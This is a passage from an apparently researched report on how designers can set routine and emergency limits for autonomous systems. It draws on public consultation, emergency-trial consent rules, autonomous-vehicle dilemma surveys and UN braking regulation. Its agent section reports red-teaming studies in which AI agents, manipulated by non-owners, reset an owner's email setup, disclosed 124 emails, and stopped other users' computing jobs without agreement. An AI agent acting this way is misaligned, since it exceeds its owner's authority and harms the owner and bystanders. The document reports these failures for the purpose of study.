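If 95% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a statement, it scores 0.57 (0.95 × 0.60), which is below the cut-off of 0.723. The statement would fail even if group A were twice as large as group B, in which case 83% of all voters would support it. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as the one Anthropic had written for its Claude models, rather than on grounds of fairness.

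Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotypes. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and human raters noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The researchers did not directly measure how well either model followed its principles.

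This method has two gaps when applied to emergencies. Participants voted on each principle separately, which left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The researchers also removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity", because their chatbot could not report anything. A software agent with access to email can, so people writing rules for agents would need to discuss such statements.

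### Starting from examples

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how members of the public judged examples instead of proposing principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking and wrote criteria for judging the responses. They did not have to read OpenAI's Model Spec.

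OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated system each drafted changes to bring the Model Spec closer to participants' views. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidelines on political content.

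This was consultation in Delgado and colleagues' terms, because OpenAI chose the prompts and made the final decisions. OpenAI did not show participants the final wording, so they could not say whether it captured what they meant. Participants also judged each response without weighing one principle against another.

None of these three processes covered when an agent may act without permission. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a project that comes somewhat closer, because it dealt with a system that a city uses to carry out its policies. City staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups spent three stages learning about the system and the city's public register of algorithms before they mapped the system together. People setting limits for a software agent would need similar preparation.

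*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a way to involve people in individual decisions. The researchers built AI systems from models contributed by different stakeholders, and they propose, but did not test, having these models vote on what to do, as in WeBuildAI. For the suspicious payment at 3 a.m., models contributed by tenants, landlords and a bank could each rank waiting, holding and blocking while the people themselves are asleep. But Delgado and colleagues warn that such models become outdated as people's preferences change, so contributors would need to update them regularly.

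### Consulting a community before an emergency

A patient whose heart has stopped can't agree to join a trial of a new treatment, and there may be no time to find a relative. Since 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed some trials to go ahead without consent. In its guidance, the FDA explains that many emergency treatments had become standard without proper testing, and that trials later showed some to be useless or harmful.

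eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets out the conditions. The patient's life must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must offer a prospect of direct benefit to the patient. Treatment must also have to start before anyone could obtain consent, and there must be no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. An ethics board has to approve each trial.

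Before the emergency, the researchers must consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which its patients will come, and publish the plans and risks. During the emergency, they must try to reach the patient's legal representative or, failing that, a relative who can object. Afterwards, someone must tell the patient as soon as possible, and the patient can leave the trial without penalty. A designer could similarly require a payment agent to agree on the rule in advance, try to reach its owner while there is time, tell her what happened and let her withdraw permission.

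*Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) examined the consultation surveys that researchers had submitted to the FDA by October 2017. Researchers had submitted surveys for 27 of 41 trials, and 42,448 people had answered them. About 41% of these people were reached by dialling random telephone numbers, and the rest in settings such as community meetings and fairs. The surveys asked four kinds of question.

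| What people were asked to accept | Number of answers | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Running the trial in their community | 14,267 | 86.5% |
| Being enrolled themselves | 34,671 | 73.0% |
| Having a family member enrolled | 6,428 | 68.6% |
| Research without consent in principle | 16,995 | 58.4% |

Many more people accepted a particular trial in their own community than accepted the principle behind it. Part of the gap may be because different people answered different questions. The wording also varied, sometimes between hospitals in the same trial. Some surveys asked whether people would "want" to be enrolled, and others asked whether they would "be okay with" it. A designer should therefore not treat approval of one emergency action as approval of emergency powers in general, or the reverse.

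The people consulted also differed from the patients who later took part. Men made up 42.9% of those surveyed but 65.6% of those enrolled. African Americans made up 16.7% of those surveyed in the United States and 29.3% of those enrolled there. This probably made approval look too high, because surveyed groups with more men or more African Americans tended to approve less.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. For the question about being enrolled oneself, the odds of approval were 16% lower for every extra ten percentage points of men in a surveyed group. The gap between 42.9% and 65.6% is 2.27 such steps:

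- odds of approval in the surveys: 0.73 ÷ 0.27 = 2.70
- odds with as many men as in the trials: 2.70 × 0.84^2.27 = 1.82
- approval with as many men as in the trials: 1.82 ÷ (1 + 1.82) = 65%

Given the statistical uncertainty in the 16% figure, the result could be anywhere from 58% to 71%. A pattern across groups also may not hold for individuals, so the calculation shows only that the mismatch could be large enough to matter.

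*Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent consultation in more detail. The trial compared two common sedatives that doctors give before inserting a breathing tube. Trial staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms, held nine town halls with 156 people in total and ran nine small-group sessions with another 82. In the survey, 92% either agreed with running the trial without consent or were indifferent. This figure isn't comparable with the one from Feldman and colleagues, who did not count neutral answers as approval. People also had less reason to object than in most such trials, because doctors already used both drugs routinely.

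The small-group sessions led the researchers to revise the documents for patients and the way staff approached families. Anyone who did not want to be enrolled could ask for a medical bracelet that said so. Each site spent an average of 139 staff hours and about $18,800 on consultation and publicity. A car company can afford that, but it could be a lot for a small software developer.

### Objections to participation

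Participation can be a token gesture. The FDA has not said how much approval a trial needs, and *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* notes that researchers do not have to show how successful their consultation was. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane and colleagues point out that someone can be included in a group without really participating. *The Right to AI* (2025) adds that repeated consultation without tangible results may wear people out.

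One practitioner told Delgado and colleagues that even two hours of participation was "better than nothing". The researchers disagree, because a token process can exploit participants or replace one that would have given them real influence. A company can answer this criticism by publishing what people asked for, what it changed and why it rejected the rest. OpenAI did part of this when it released its participants' answers and acknowledged rejecting some proposals.

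Another objection is that participants may not represent the people the system affects. All but one of the WeBuildAI participants were white, and nobody who ate the donated food took part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally knew nothing about the delivery process and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the pantries and shelters spoke on their behalf. Targeted recruitment can help. Lewis and colleagues held one session for Black participants, who said the team would have to work actively to earn trust because of past research abuses.

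Even a representative group can outvote the people with most at stake. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule. The criticism is only partly fair, because a statement needed strong support in both opinion groups. But the software grouped people by how they voted, so wheelchair users who voted like their neighbours on most statements would have had no special say over one that mainly affected them. A designer can avoid this by reporting approval separately for the people a rule could hurt.

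People may also have no power to refuse the system itself. In *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) draw on Detroit's food sovereignty movement to argue that top-down governance often leaves marginalised communities with little power to address harms until after they occur. In *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People*, Young says that affected communities direct developers towards real problems, which is a reply to companies that may worry giving people more control would slow them down.

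In emergency medicine, an ethics board can reject a trial, and an individual can opt out by wearing a bracelet. A pedestrian has no similar way to opt out when a driverless bus comes down her street, so refusal has to be collective. For example, residents could be allowed to keep the bus away from a school.

Rules written by the public may also be too general to use. *C3AI* (2025) cites research in which a few general principles made AI assistants relatively harmless, but specific principles were better for controlling the details of their behaviour. For example, "protect people from harm" doesn't specify how hard an automated bus should brake when some passengers are standing. Participants can address this by judging examples, writing a rule that fits their judgements and testing it on new examples.

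### A session plan

Suppose a town wants to introduce driverless minibuses in which some passengers will stand. A good starting point is the small-group session that Lewis and colleagues used, in which 8 to 12 paid participants meet for two hours with a trained moderator. Setting two kinds of limit will take longer, so the plan below allows three hours.

The operator could invite six people who would ride the bus and six who would only encounter it on the street. The riders should include a wheelchair user and someone with poor balance. The bystanders should include a cyclist, a parent of young children and someone with impaired sight. The moderator should not work for the operator.

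Before the session, the operator states in writing which decisions are open, including which streets the bus may use, and promises to respond to every proposal. Participants ride in the bus, if they can do so safely, and feel several ordinary stops.

| Minutes | What participants do | What the moderator records |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Learn what the bus can and cannot do, and which decisions are open | Questions and early objections |
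| 20–45 | List situations in which the bus might brake, and sort them into routine, emergency and unclear | The list, including disagreements |
| 45–75 | Write down a braking limit for each of four situations, working alone; half the group starts with the emergencies | Routine and emergency limits, with riders and bystanders kept separate |
| 75–90 | Take a break | A chart of everyone's limits, without names |
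| 90–130 | Discuss the largest differences and suggest options the operator has missed | Reasons and new options |
| 130–150 | Revise their limits alone and note anything they would refuse outright | Final limits and refusals |
| 150–180 | Draft a routine rule and an emergency rule, then test both on new situations | The draft, and the situations in which it fails |

Each situation needs to state the likely consequences for everyone involved. An emergency card might read:

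*The bus is travelling at 30 km/h when a child steps out 12 metres ahead. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it will hit the child at about 17 km/h. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it will stop just in time, but many standing passengers will fall, including some who are holding a pole. How hard may it brake?*

These figures assume the bus brakes instantly. A card for a routine situation could describe the same bus approaching a red light, where braking gently delays the bus by only a few seconds.

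Afterwards, the operator turns the draft into a specification and sends the final wording to all 12 participants, so they can check whether it matches what they meant. The operator should consult them again after any serious incident.

A group of 12 is too small to measure what share of affected people would accept a limit, but it can reveal situations and options that the operator has overlooked. If one affected person in ten has a particular concern, a randomly chosen group of 12 has a 72% chance of including at least one of them, and three such groups together have a 98% chance. *Community Consultation for Planned Emergent Use Research* (Smischney, Pannu and colleagues, 2018) describes four focus groups held for a planned emergency trial. After the groups have met, the operator can use a scenario survey to find out how many people accept each limit.

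The operator should not simply average the answers. If riders would allow 2 m/s² on the emergency card and bystanders want 3 m/s², then with a limit of 2.5 m/s², the bus would still hit the child at 11 km/h and many standing passengers would fall.

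## When users and bystanders want different things

Discussion can clear up misunderstandings between the minibus's riders and bystanders, but it doesn't change which of them gets hurt when the bus brakes too hard or too gently.

Companies also hear much more from users than from bystanders. A passenger chooses a self-driving taxi, pays for it and rates the ride. A cyclist can complain about the taxi's driving, but she isn't a customer and can't switch to a competitor. Suppose that a taxi carries one passenger and passes 50 pedestrians and cyclists on each trip, that one passenger in ten leaves a rating, and that one bystander in 10,000 complains. After 10,000 trips, the company has 1,000 ratings and 50 complaints, although bystanders outnumbered passengers by 50 to one. Engineers who adjust the driving in response to this feedback will mostly be responding to passengers.

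Bystanders are also easier to hurt. Pedestrians account for 21% of road deaths worldwide, according to World Health Organization figures cited in *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026). If Starr was right that people tolerate less risk when others impose it on them, bystanders will want stricter limits than passengers even where the danger is the same.

### Approving of a car but not buying it

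*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents about self-driving cars that could save pedestrians only by killing their own passengers. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in the second, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

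People were less willing to buy such a car than to approve of it. Participants in the third survey imagined riding with a family member. On average they still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not, but their median likelihood of buying a car programmed to make that sacrifice was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points between several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

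Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people thought everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, yet each person had a reason to want an exception. Governments often solve such problems by making everyone follow the same rule, but participants mostly opposed a law, and their median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without regulation to 21 with it. The researchers warn that regulation could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

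That could easily happen. Suppose self-driving cars prevent 500 deaths a year, and a rule about sacrificing passengers would prevent another five. If the rule put off one buyer in 100, the cars would prevent about 500 deaths (505 × 0.99), the same as without the rule.

*Commentary: The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* objects that the scenarios gave only partial information and that the questions may have produced the conflict. It proposes asking people about their own purchases and other people's side by side. That would be a useful check, although the gap also appeared in the fourth survey, which had already asked about both.

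Later research has also found this gap. In *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, Gill (2021) asked people whether a car should protect passengers, protect pedestrians or give neither priority. More people chose to protect passengers when the car was for their own use than when the question was about self-driving cars in general. The gap remained when Gill told people what most others had chosen, made "no priority" the default, or said that their choice would be publicly visible.

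In Gill's American sample, the people most eager to buy a self-driving car, about a quarter of the total, were more likely than the rest to favour passengers, and they wanted the same for other people's cars. A company that learns from its first customers may therefore favour passengers more than later customers would.

However, buyers do not always prefer a car that puts them first. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China about four kinds of car.

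| What the car does | Would design it | Would buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifices the few to save the many | 56% | 44% |
| Minimises the highest risk of death that anyone faces | 58% | 56% |
| Protects its owner | 39% | 42% |
| "Hybrid": protects its owner against pedestrians, but otherwise saves the larger group of pedestrians | 84% | 77% |

Sui presents the hybrid as a balance between avoiding self-sacrifice and minimising harm. But when the owner's life conflicts with pedestrians' lives, the hybrid does exactly what the owner-protecting car does, and only 42% would buy that one. The hybrid's description mentioned saving the many, while the description of the owner-protecting car referred directly to sacrificing pedestrians. Participants also always saw the hybrid last, after the drawbacks of the alternatives. People may therefore accept or reject the same treatment of bystanders depending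 on how a company describes it.

### The view from the pavement

Most of these questions ask people to answer as a buyer or an onlooker. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) randomly assigned 1,390 people across four experiments to imagine being the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. People who imagined being pedestrians were always the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who imagined being passengers were always the least willing.

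They still agreed on more than this suggests. Most people in the passenger role would sacrifice one passenger to save two or more pedestrians. When there were several passengers in the car and one pedestrian on the road, preferences shifted towards saving the passengers. A fifth experiment used a questioning technique that hides each person's answer, and found no sign that people had been pretending to be selfless.

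Observers tended to side with whichever group was larger. They agreed with the pedestrians when five or more pedestrians were in danger, and in one experiment they agreed with the passengers when the car carried two or more. A survey that asks the public to judge as observers therefore cannot replace asking the people in the smaller group.

Critics say that these dilemmas are too rare and artificial to guide design. Gill summarises their argument that a car would struggle to recognise such a situation and that real outcomes are uncertain. In a survey described in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not that produced the best outcome. This suggests a simple default for the cases that do occur.

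Gill replies that buyers care about these dilemmas anyway. When 1,006 Americans divided 100 points among ten challenges facing self-driving cars, the choice between passenger and pedestrian received 13.8 points, more than bad weather (12.1) or recognising objects (11.4). This shows that people worry about the dilemma but doesn't show that it is common. Bonnefon and colleagues give a better reply in later work, which Gill cites. A car shifts small risks between people all the time, for example by leaving a cyclist more or less room, and over millions of trips some of those risks result in deaths.

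In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) studied this everyday version with a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany. Each saw a self-driving car between two other road users and moved it left or right in 99 small steps. A collision was least likely in the middle, and moving the car towards either road user made hitting that one more likely. Participants moved the car away from vehicles with more people in them. They did this even when they imagined being inside the car, although the move raised their own risk for the benefit of strangers. In a follow-up, 92% of 108 participants knew that the middle was the safest place.

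So the social dilemma may be weaker when the risks are small. But moving a car on a screen requires no real sacrifice, and the shifts were modest, about two steps for each extra person on one side.

Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was not statistically significant. They moved closer to the cyclist when the car on the other side had more people in it. They had been told that any collision would kill everyone involved, so the cyclist was no more vulnerable than anyone else. On a real road, a cyclist can die in a collision that leaves the people in the car unhurt, so designers should not take a passing distance from this study.

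### Stuck behind a cyclist

Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts from universities and industry about a more ordinary conflict. In a video, a self-driving car takes a passenger to an important meeting and comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double solid lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. The experts consistently put safety first but were more flexible about the law, and they weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against each other. The researchers concluded that a car may sometimes break a traffic rule when following it would undermine something more important, provided the exception is limited and justified. They chose the participants for their expertise in automated vehicles, so nobody took part specifically as a cyclist.

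In another paper, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turned a similar situation into numbers. They scored four manoeuvres from the viewpoints of a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the line. The driver's score falls when the car has been stuck for too long. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes too close or follows for too long. Each viewpoint gets a score from 0 to 1 at every moment, which the researchers average over the manoeuvre and then combine:

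total = B × (policymaker's weight × score + driver's weight × score + cyclist's weight × score)

The weights add up to 1. The balance factor B equals 1 when the weights are equal and falls to 0 if anyone's weight is 0.

With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, partly because staying behind was unpleasant for the cyclist too. In a field test the paper cites, cyclists sped up and changed their position when an automated vehicle followed them for a long time. Designers could miss this if they assume that caution always suits bystanders.

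However, averaging makes a close pass look better than it is. If the car is dangerously close for one second of a 20-second manoeuvre, a score of zero for that second lowers the cyclist's average by at most 0.05. It would make more sense to judge danger by her lowest score.

The balance factor does not protect the cyclist either. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four manoeuvres by the same number and can't change which one the car chooses. A designer can use it to detect lopsided weights, but protecting the cyclist requires a limit on what the car may do to her.

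An assertive driving mode in effect gives the driver's preferences more weight. Suryana and colleagues cite a software update that disabled a "rolling stop" function in Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, which had let cars pass a stop sign without stopping completely. A passenger who likes that style saves a few seconds at each junction, but a pedestrian about to cross can't tell which mode the car is in.

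It would be reasonable to let users choose settings whose drawbacks affect only them, such as how firmly the car accelerates on an empty road, but they should not be able to reduce the room it leaves for a cyclist. Some assertiveness may help bystanders, since a car that hesitates at every junction is hard to predict and holds up the people behind it. The company could test this by asking pedestrians and cyclists to rate encounters with the car in each mode, without telling them which mode it was in.

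The stakes grow with the number of cars. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes the robotaxi company Waymo deploying cars to 15 US cities while they keep encountering situations their software has no set response for. A software change could alter how close the cars pass to cyclists in all those cities at once.

### Three ways to pass a cyclist

Suppose a designer has asked passengers and cyclists to score three options from 0 to 10. The scores are invented.

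| Option | User | Cyclist | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Pass close | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Pass slowly with more room | 5 | 6 | 11 |

If the car picks the option with the highest total score, it passes close. If it picks the option that is best for whoever does worst, it passes slowly, because the lower of the two scores is 5, compared with 2 for waiting and 3 for a close pass. If the designer requires a score of at least 7 for cyclists, the car has to wait, because no other option meets that requirement.

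A designer who dislikes the close pass might try giving the cyclist more weight. If w is the cyclist's share of the weight, the score of each option is:

weighted score = (1 − w) × user's score + w × cyclist's score

The close pass has the highest weighted score when w is below 0.54, and waiting has the highest above that. The slow pass never scores highest, even though it looks like the natural compromise. Suryana and colleagues likewise found that small changes in the weights could abruptly change the chosen manoeuvre.

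Multiplying the two scores does select the slow pass, with 30 points against 27 for the close pass and 18 for waiting. It also avoids a weakness of adding them, which works only if a point means the same to both people. If the cyclists had used a scale from 0 to 20 and doubled all their scores, the sums would be 20 for waiting, 17 for the slow pass and 15 for the close pass, and the car would wait. The products would all double, so their order would stay the same.

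Protecting whoever does worst also requires comparing one person's scores with another's. A minimum does not, because the designer sets it on the cyclist's own scale. It can also be a distance in metres, which an inspector could check. But a minimum ignores how much the user loses. With a minimum of 7, the car would wait behind the cyclist whether the passenger was going to the shops or having a heart attack.

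### A medical emergency on board

Now suppose the passenger has collapsed and needs a hospital. Her scores change to 0 for waiting, 10 for the close pass and 6 for the slow one. The cyclist's scores stay the same, because the emergency doesn't make a close pass safer for her.

| Rule | Routine | Medical emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | Pass close | Pass close |
| Best for whoever does worst | Pass slowly | Pass slowly |
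| Cyclist minimum of 7, then the user's best option | Wait | Wait |
| Cyclist minimum of 5, then the user's best option | Pass slowly | Pass slowly |

None of these rules automatically gives a different result in an emergency. For the car to wait in routine traffic but pass slowly in the emergency, someone has to lower the cyclist's minimum from 7 to 5 for the emergency. Lowering it to 3 would also permit the close pass, so an instruction to relax the limit in an emergency has to include the new minimum.

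In the situation that Suryana and colleagues scored, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with a limit of 30 km/h. Over 500 metres, waiting behind her takes six minutes instead of one, and those five minutes could matter to someone whose heart has stopped. But driving the 50 metres around her at 15 km/h instead of 30 adds only six seconds. The emergency may justify crossing the line, but it is little reason to squeeze past. The slow pass probably deserves a higher user score than 6, and a score of 8 or more would also give it the highest sum.

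Someone still has to decide when the minimum drops. The passenger is a poor choice, because she gets the benefit while the cyclist takes the risk. If she could lower the minimum by pressing an emergency button, a passenger with an important meeting might press it too. The company has a similar conflict of interest, since late passengers complain.

The cyclist could agree by waving the car past, but only for herself. A car also can't count on getting such a signal or on her understanding what it intends to do. Ye and colleagues tested signals from cars to pedestrians with 45 people in virtual reality, who crossed a four-lane street while driverless cars displayed messages. A message from a car giving way in one lane could mislead people about a car in another lane. When only some of the cars were giving way, instructions such as "Walk" caused more misjudgements than descriptions such as "Braking".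 The participants were aged 20 to 28 and most worked or did research in transport, so older people or children might have done worse.

It is therefore better to set the lower minimum in advance. A public authority could do this after consulting both cyclists and passengers, and no emergency could reduce the distance further. The passenger or a remote operator would then report the facts, such as an unconscious person on board, but would not choose the distance. The company should also have to report each use of the lower minimum, so that the authority can see whether emergencies become suspiciously common.

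### An agent's owner and everyone else

A software agent can harm bystanders too, for example by passing on their private messages or cancelling their bookings. Anthropic's guidance distinguishes between considering third parties' interests and following their orders, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents what can happen when an agent confuses the two. In the study, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts and could talk to people other than their owners.

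A researcher who was not the agent's owner sent it a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. The agent agreed, within limits, but later revealed that a secret existed. She then asked it to delete the email. It had no tool for that, so it suggested resetting the whole email account, and did so after she approved twice. The reset deleted the agent's local email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall. The secret email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

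The agent therefore failed both people. As the paper points out, it could have told the researcher to change her password. It could also have asked its owner before disabling anything. An agent's duty to protect someone's secret does not give that person authority over the owner's property.

Another researcher falsely told the same agent that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails, including other people's. The agent sent him the details of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine. The disclosure harmed the agent's owner and other bystanders. The paper was meant to show that such failures are possible, and it does not estimate how often they happen.

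When everyone has an agent, each user is also a bystander to the other users' agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams of agents that each served one person. They used 77 scenarios in which people shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. The teams produced worse results for the group than the coordinator did in all four types of setting.

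In one setting, agents arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as teams whose agents could message each other. At least one agent in the team edited the order or booking against the request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. Often the agent that placed the order had not yet read the message about the request. When the researchers blocked checkout until that agent had read its messages, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents met the request in 73% of runs that had previously failed, compared with 46% when they tried again without this block.

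The shared computing budget raised the same problem as the close pass. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had a higher total value, so a designer who measured only the total would have rewarded agents for interfering with other users' jobs.

Agents can also be too considerate. The clinic's calendar was full, so an agent had to move a routine appointment for an urgent patient to be seen in time. The agents succeeded if they booked the urgent appointment by its deadline and found the displaced patient a new time. Claude Opus 5 teams did this for 70.5% of urgent patients. When they failed, they often booked the urgent patient on a later day instead of moving someone else. The researchers then told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on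 relevant information whoever supplied it, and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

In that setting, the bystander lost a convenient appointment but got another one. The owner of a software agent could agree to a similar rule that lets the agent inconvenience others in an emergency if it tells them and repairs the damage. The rule would not cover harm that nobody can repair, such as the harm from publishing a secret.

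### A veto, a weighted voice or the law

People disagree about how much power bystanders should have in these conflicts. Mayer and colleagues report that the guidelines of Germany's official ethics commission on automated driving forbid a car to sacrifice people who create no traffic risk, such as pedestrians, to save those who do. But many of the participants in Mayer and colleagues' own research would sacrifice one pedestrian to save several passengers.

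Giving each bystander a veto over ordinary risks would be unworkable. If a taxi passes 50 people on a trip and each has an independent 2% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. Most trips could not go ahead, even though 98% of bystanders had no objection. Letting people refuse as a group, as when residents keep the minibus away from a school, avoids this problem.

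A weighted voice lets bystanders influence every decision but not block it, as in the scores for the driver, policymaker and cyclist. This suits minor inconveniences such as a short delay. But somebody has to choose the weights, and Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine which weights are right. With enough passengers on board, saving each of them a little time could also outweigh a serious danger to one cyclist.

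The remaining position is that bystanders need only the law's protection, and that companies should otherwise serve their customers. The law applies to every company, so none can win passengers by leaving cyclists less room. But a general rule can fit a particular situation badly, as the double solid lines did. A European Commission report that Gill discusses applies a broader standard, treating a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash as acceptable by default if the car followed the main ethical and legal principles in the events leading up to it. That puts the emphasis on earlier decisions, such as slowing down before the crosswalk.

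The choice should depend on how serious the harm is. A minimum for bystanders makes sense where they could be seriously injured, and a weighted voice where they would only be inconvenienced. The law needs to require the minimum, because a company that adopted it alone might lose customers to competitors. Bonnefon and colleagues found strong resistance to regulation, but they had asked people to accept a car that might kill them. Passengers may object much less to giving a cyclist more room, which usually delays them by a few seconds. A survey could test this by telling passengers how long the extra room would delay them and asking whether they would still take the taxi.

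## Turning the answers into a rule that changes in an emergency

Suppose a designer has a braking limit for red lights, a higher one for emergencies and a minimum distance from cyclists. Before the car can use them, someone must specify what triggers the emergency limits, what the car may do under them and when it returns to routine driving. The company also needs a way to check afterwards whether the car was right to switch.

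### A trigger based on physics

Regulators have already written such a rule for motorways. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer and brake a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h. Drivers may use them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. (The details here come from the version in force from January 2023; a United Nations treaty record lists several later amendments.)

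The regulation defines an "imminent collision risk" as a situation leading to a collision that a braking demand below 5 m/s² cannot avoid. An "emergency manoeuvre" is what the system does in response to that risk to avoid or mitigate a collision. Any braking demand above 5 m/s² also counts as an emergency manoeuvre.

For a stationary obstacle, the car can calculate how hard it needs to brake from its speed and the distance. At 50 km/h, with an obstacle 20 metres ahead, it needs to brake at 4.8 m/s², so there is no imminent collision risk. But if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers almost three metres first and then needs 5.6 m/s², which makes the situation an emergency. The calculation therefore has to include such delays.

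An inspector can check a trigger like this, and it doesn't depend on how anyone feels. The threshold of 5 m/s² is still a choice, though. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), on emergency braking systems, starts the emergency phase at 4 m/s². At 50 km/h, using that threshold would move the trigger from 19 metres before the obstacle to 24.

The drafting records contain little about why the UN chose 5 m/s². In session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a Korean expert said in 2021 that the regulation took its reference deceleration values from the UN's braking rules for passenger cars. The same page gives 5 m/s² as the minimum braking performance that another UN regulation requires of buses and heavier lorries. Both remarks concern what brakes can do rather than what passengers would accept. Manufacturers commented on the "proposed deceleration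 thresholds" in January 2020, according to the list of papers in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*. The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has since applied the number to driver assistance systems by using the same definition.

Regulation 157 sets lower limits for less urgent manoeuvres. One is the minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car stops itself because the driver has ignored a request to take over or something has failed badly.

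| Situation | Limit |
|---|---|
| The car's own braking while it changes lanes | 2 m/s² |
| Braking it may impose on a car approaching from behind, in a regular lane change | 3.0 m/s² |
| The same, during a minimum risk manoeuvre | 3.7 m/s² |
| The car's own braking in a minimum risk manoeuvre | Aim for no more than 4.0 m/s² |
| Emergency manoeuvre | Full braking if necessary |

These limits leave a wide gap between comfort and emergency. The UN's trigger of 5 m/s² is about 0.51 g, more than double the 0.22 g that Matsui assigned to emergencies on trains. Stopping for the child who steps out in front of the town's minibus takes only 2.9 m/s², which is far below the UN's trigger but roughly enough to make standing passengers fall. The minibus therefore needs a trigger tied to its own routine limit. If that limit is 1.5 m/s², an emergency could be defined as any likely collision that braking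 at 1.5 m/s² can't prevent.

A trigger based only on braking also leaves out evasive steering. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) found the same omission in the models that Regulation 157 suggests for judging whether a system performs well enough. Adding evasive lane changes to one of these models made its standard more demanding, especially where the two vehicles' speeds differed greatly.

### How sure the car has to be

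The UN definition describes a situation that leads to a collision, but a car has only its sensor readings to go on, and these might show a shape that is probably a plastic bag. Seiniger (2021), in *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles*, explains that emergency braking typically begins one to two seconds before the calculated crash, and that drivers can always overrule it because the calculation may be wrong. The designer therefore has to decide how probable a real emergency must be before the car acts.

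Let p be that probability, C the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from failing to act in a real emergency. If the car acts, its expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it does nothing, the expected cost is pL. Acting is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

The 4% for the suspicious payment came from the same formula. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does 1,000, p only has to exceed 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.001. The car should brake hard even if there is a 99.8% chance that the shape is a bag. This assumes braking always prevents the harm from an emergency. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles to about 0.002.

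Sailors follow a similar principle without doing the calculation. The international collision rules, quoted in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022), require them to assume a risk of collision if there is any doubt.

A low threshold produces many false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 events is an emergency, where an event is anything the detector has to judge. The detector catches 99% of emergencies and gives a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless events. A million events then look like this:

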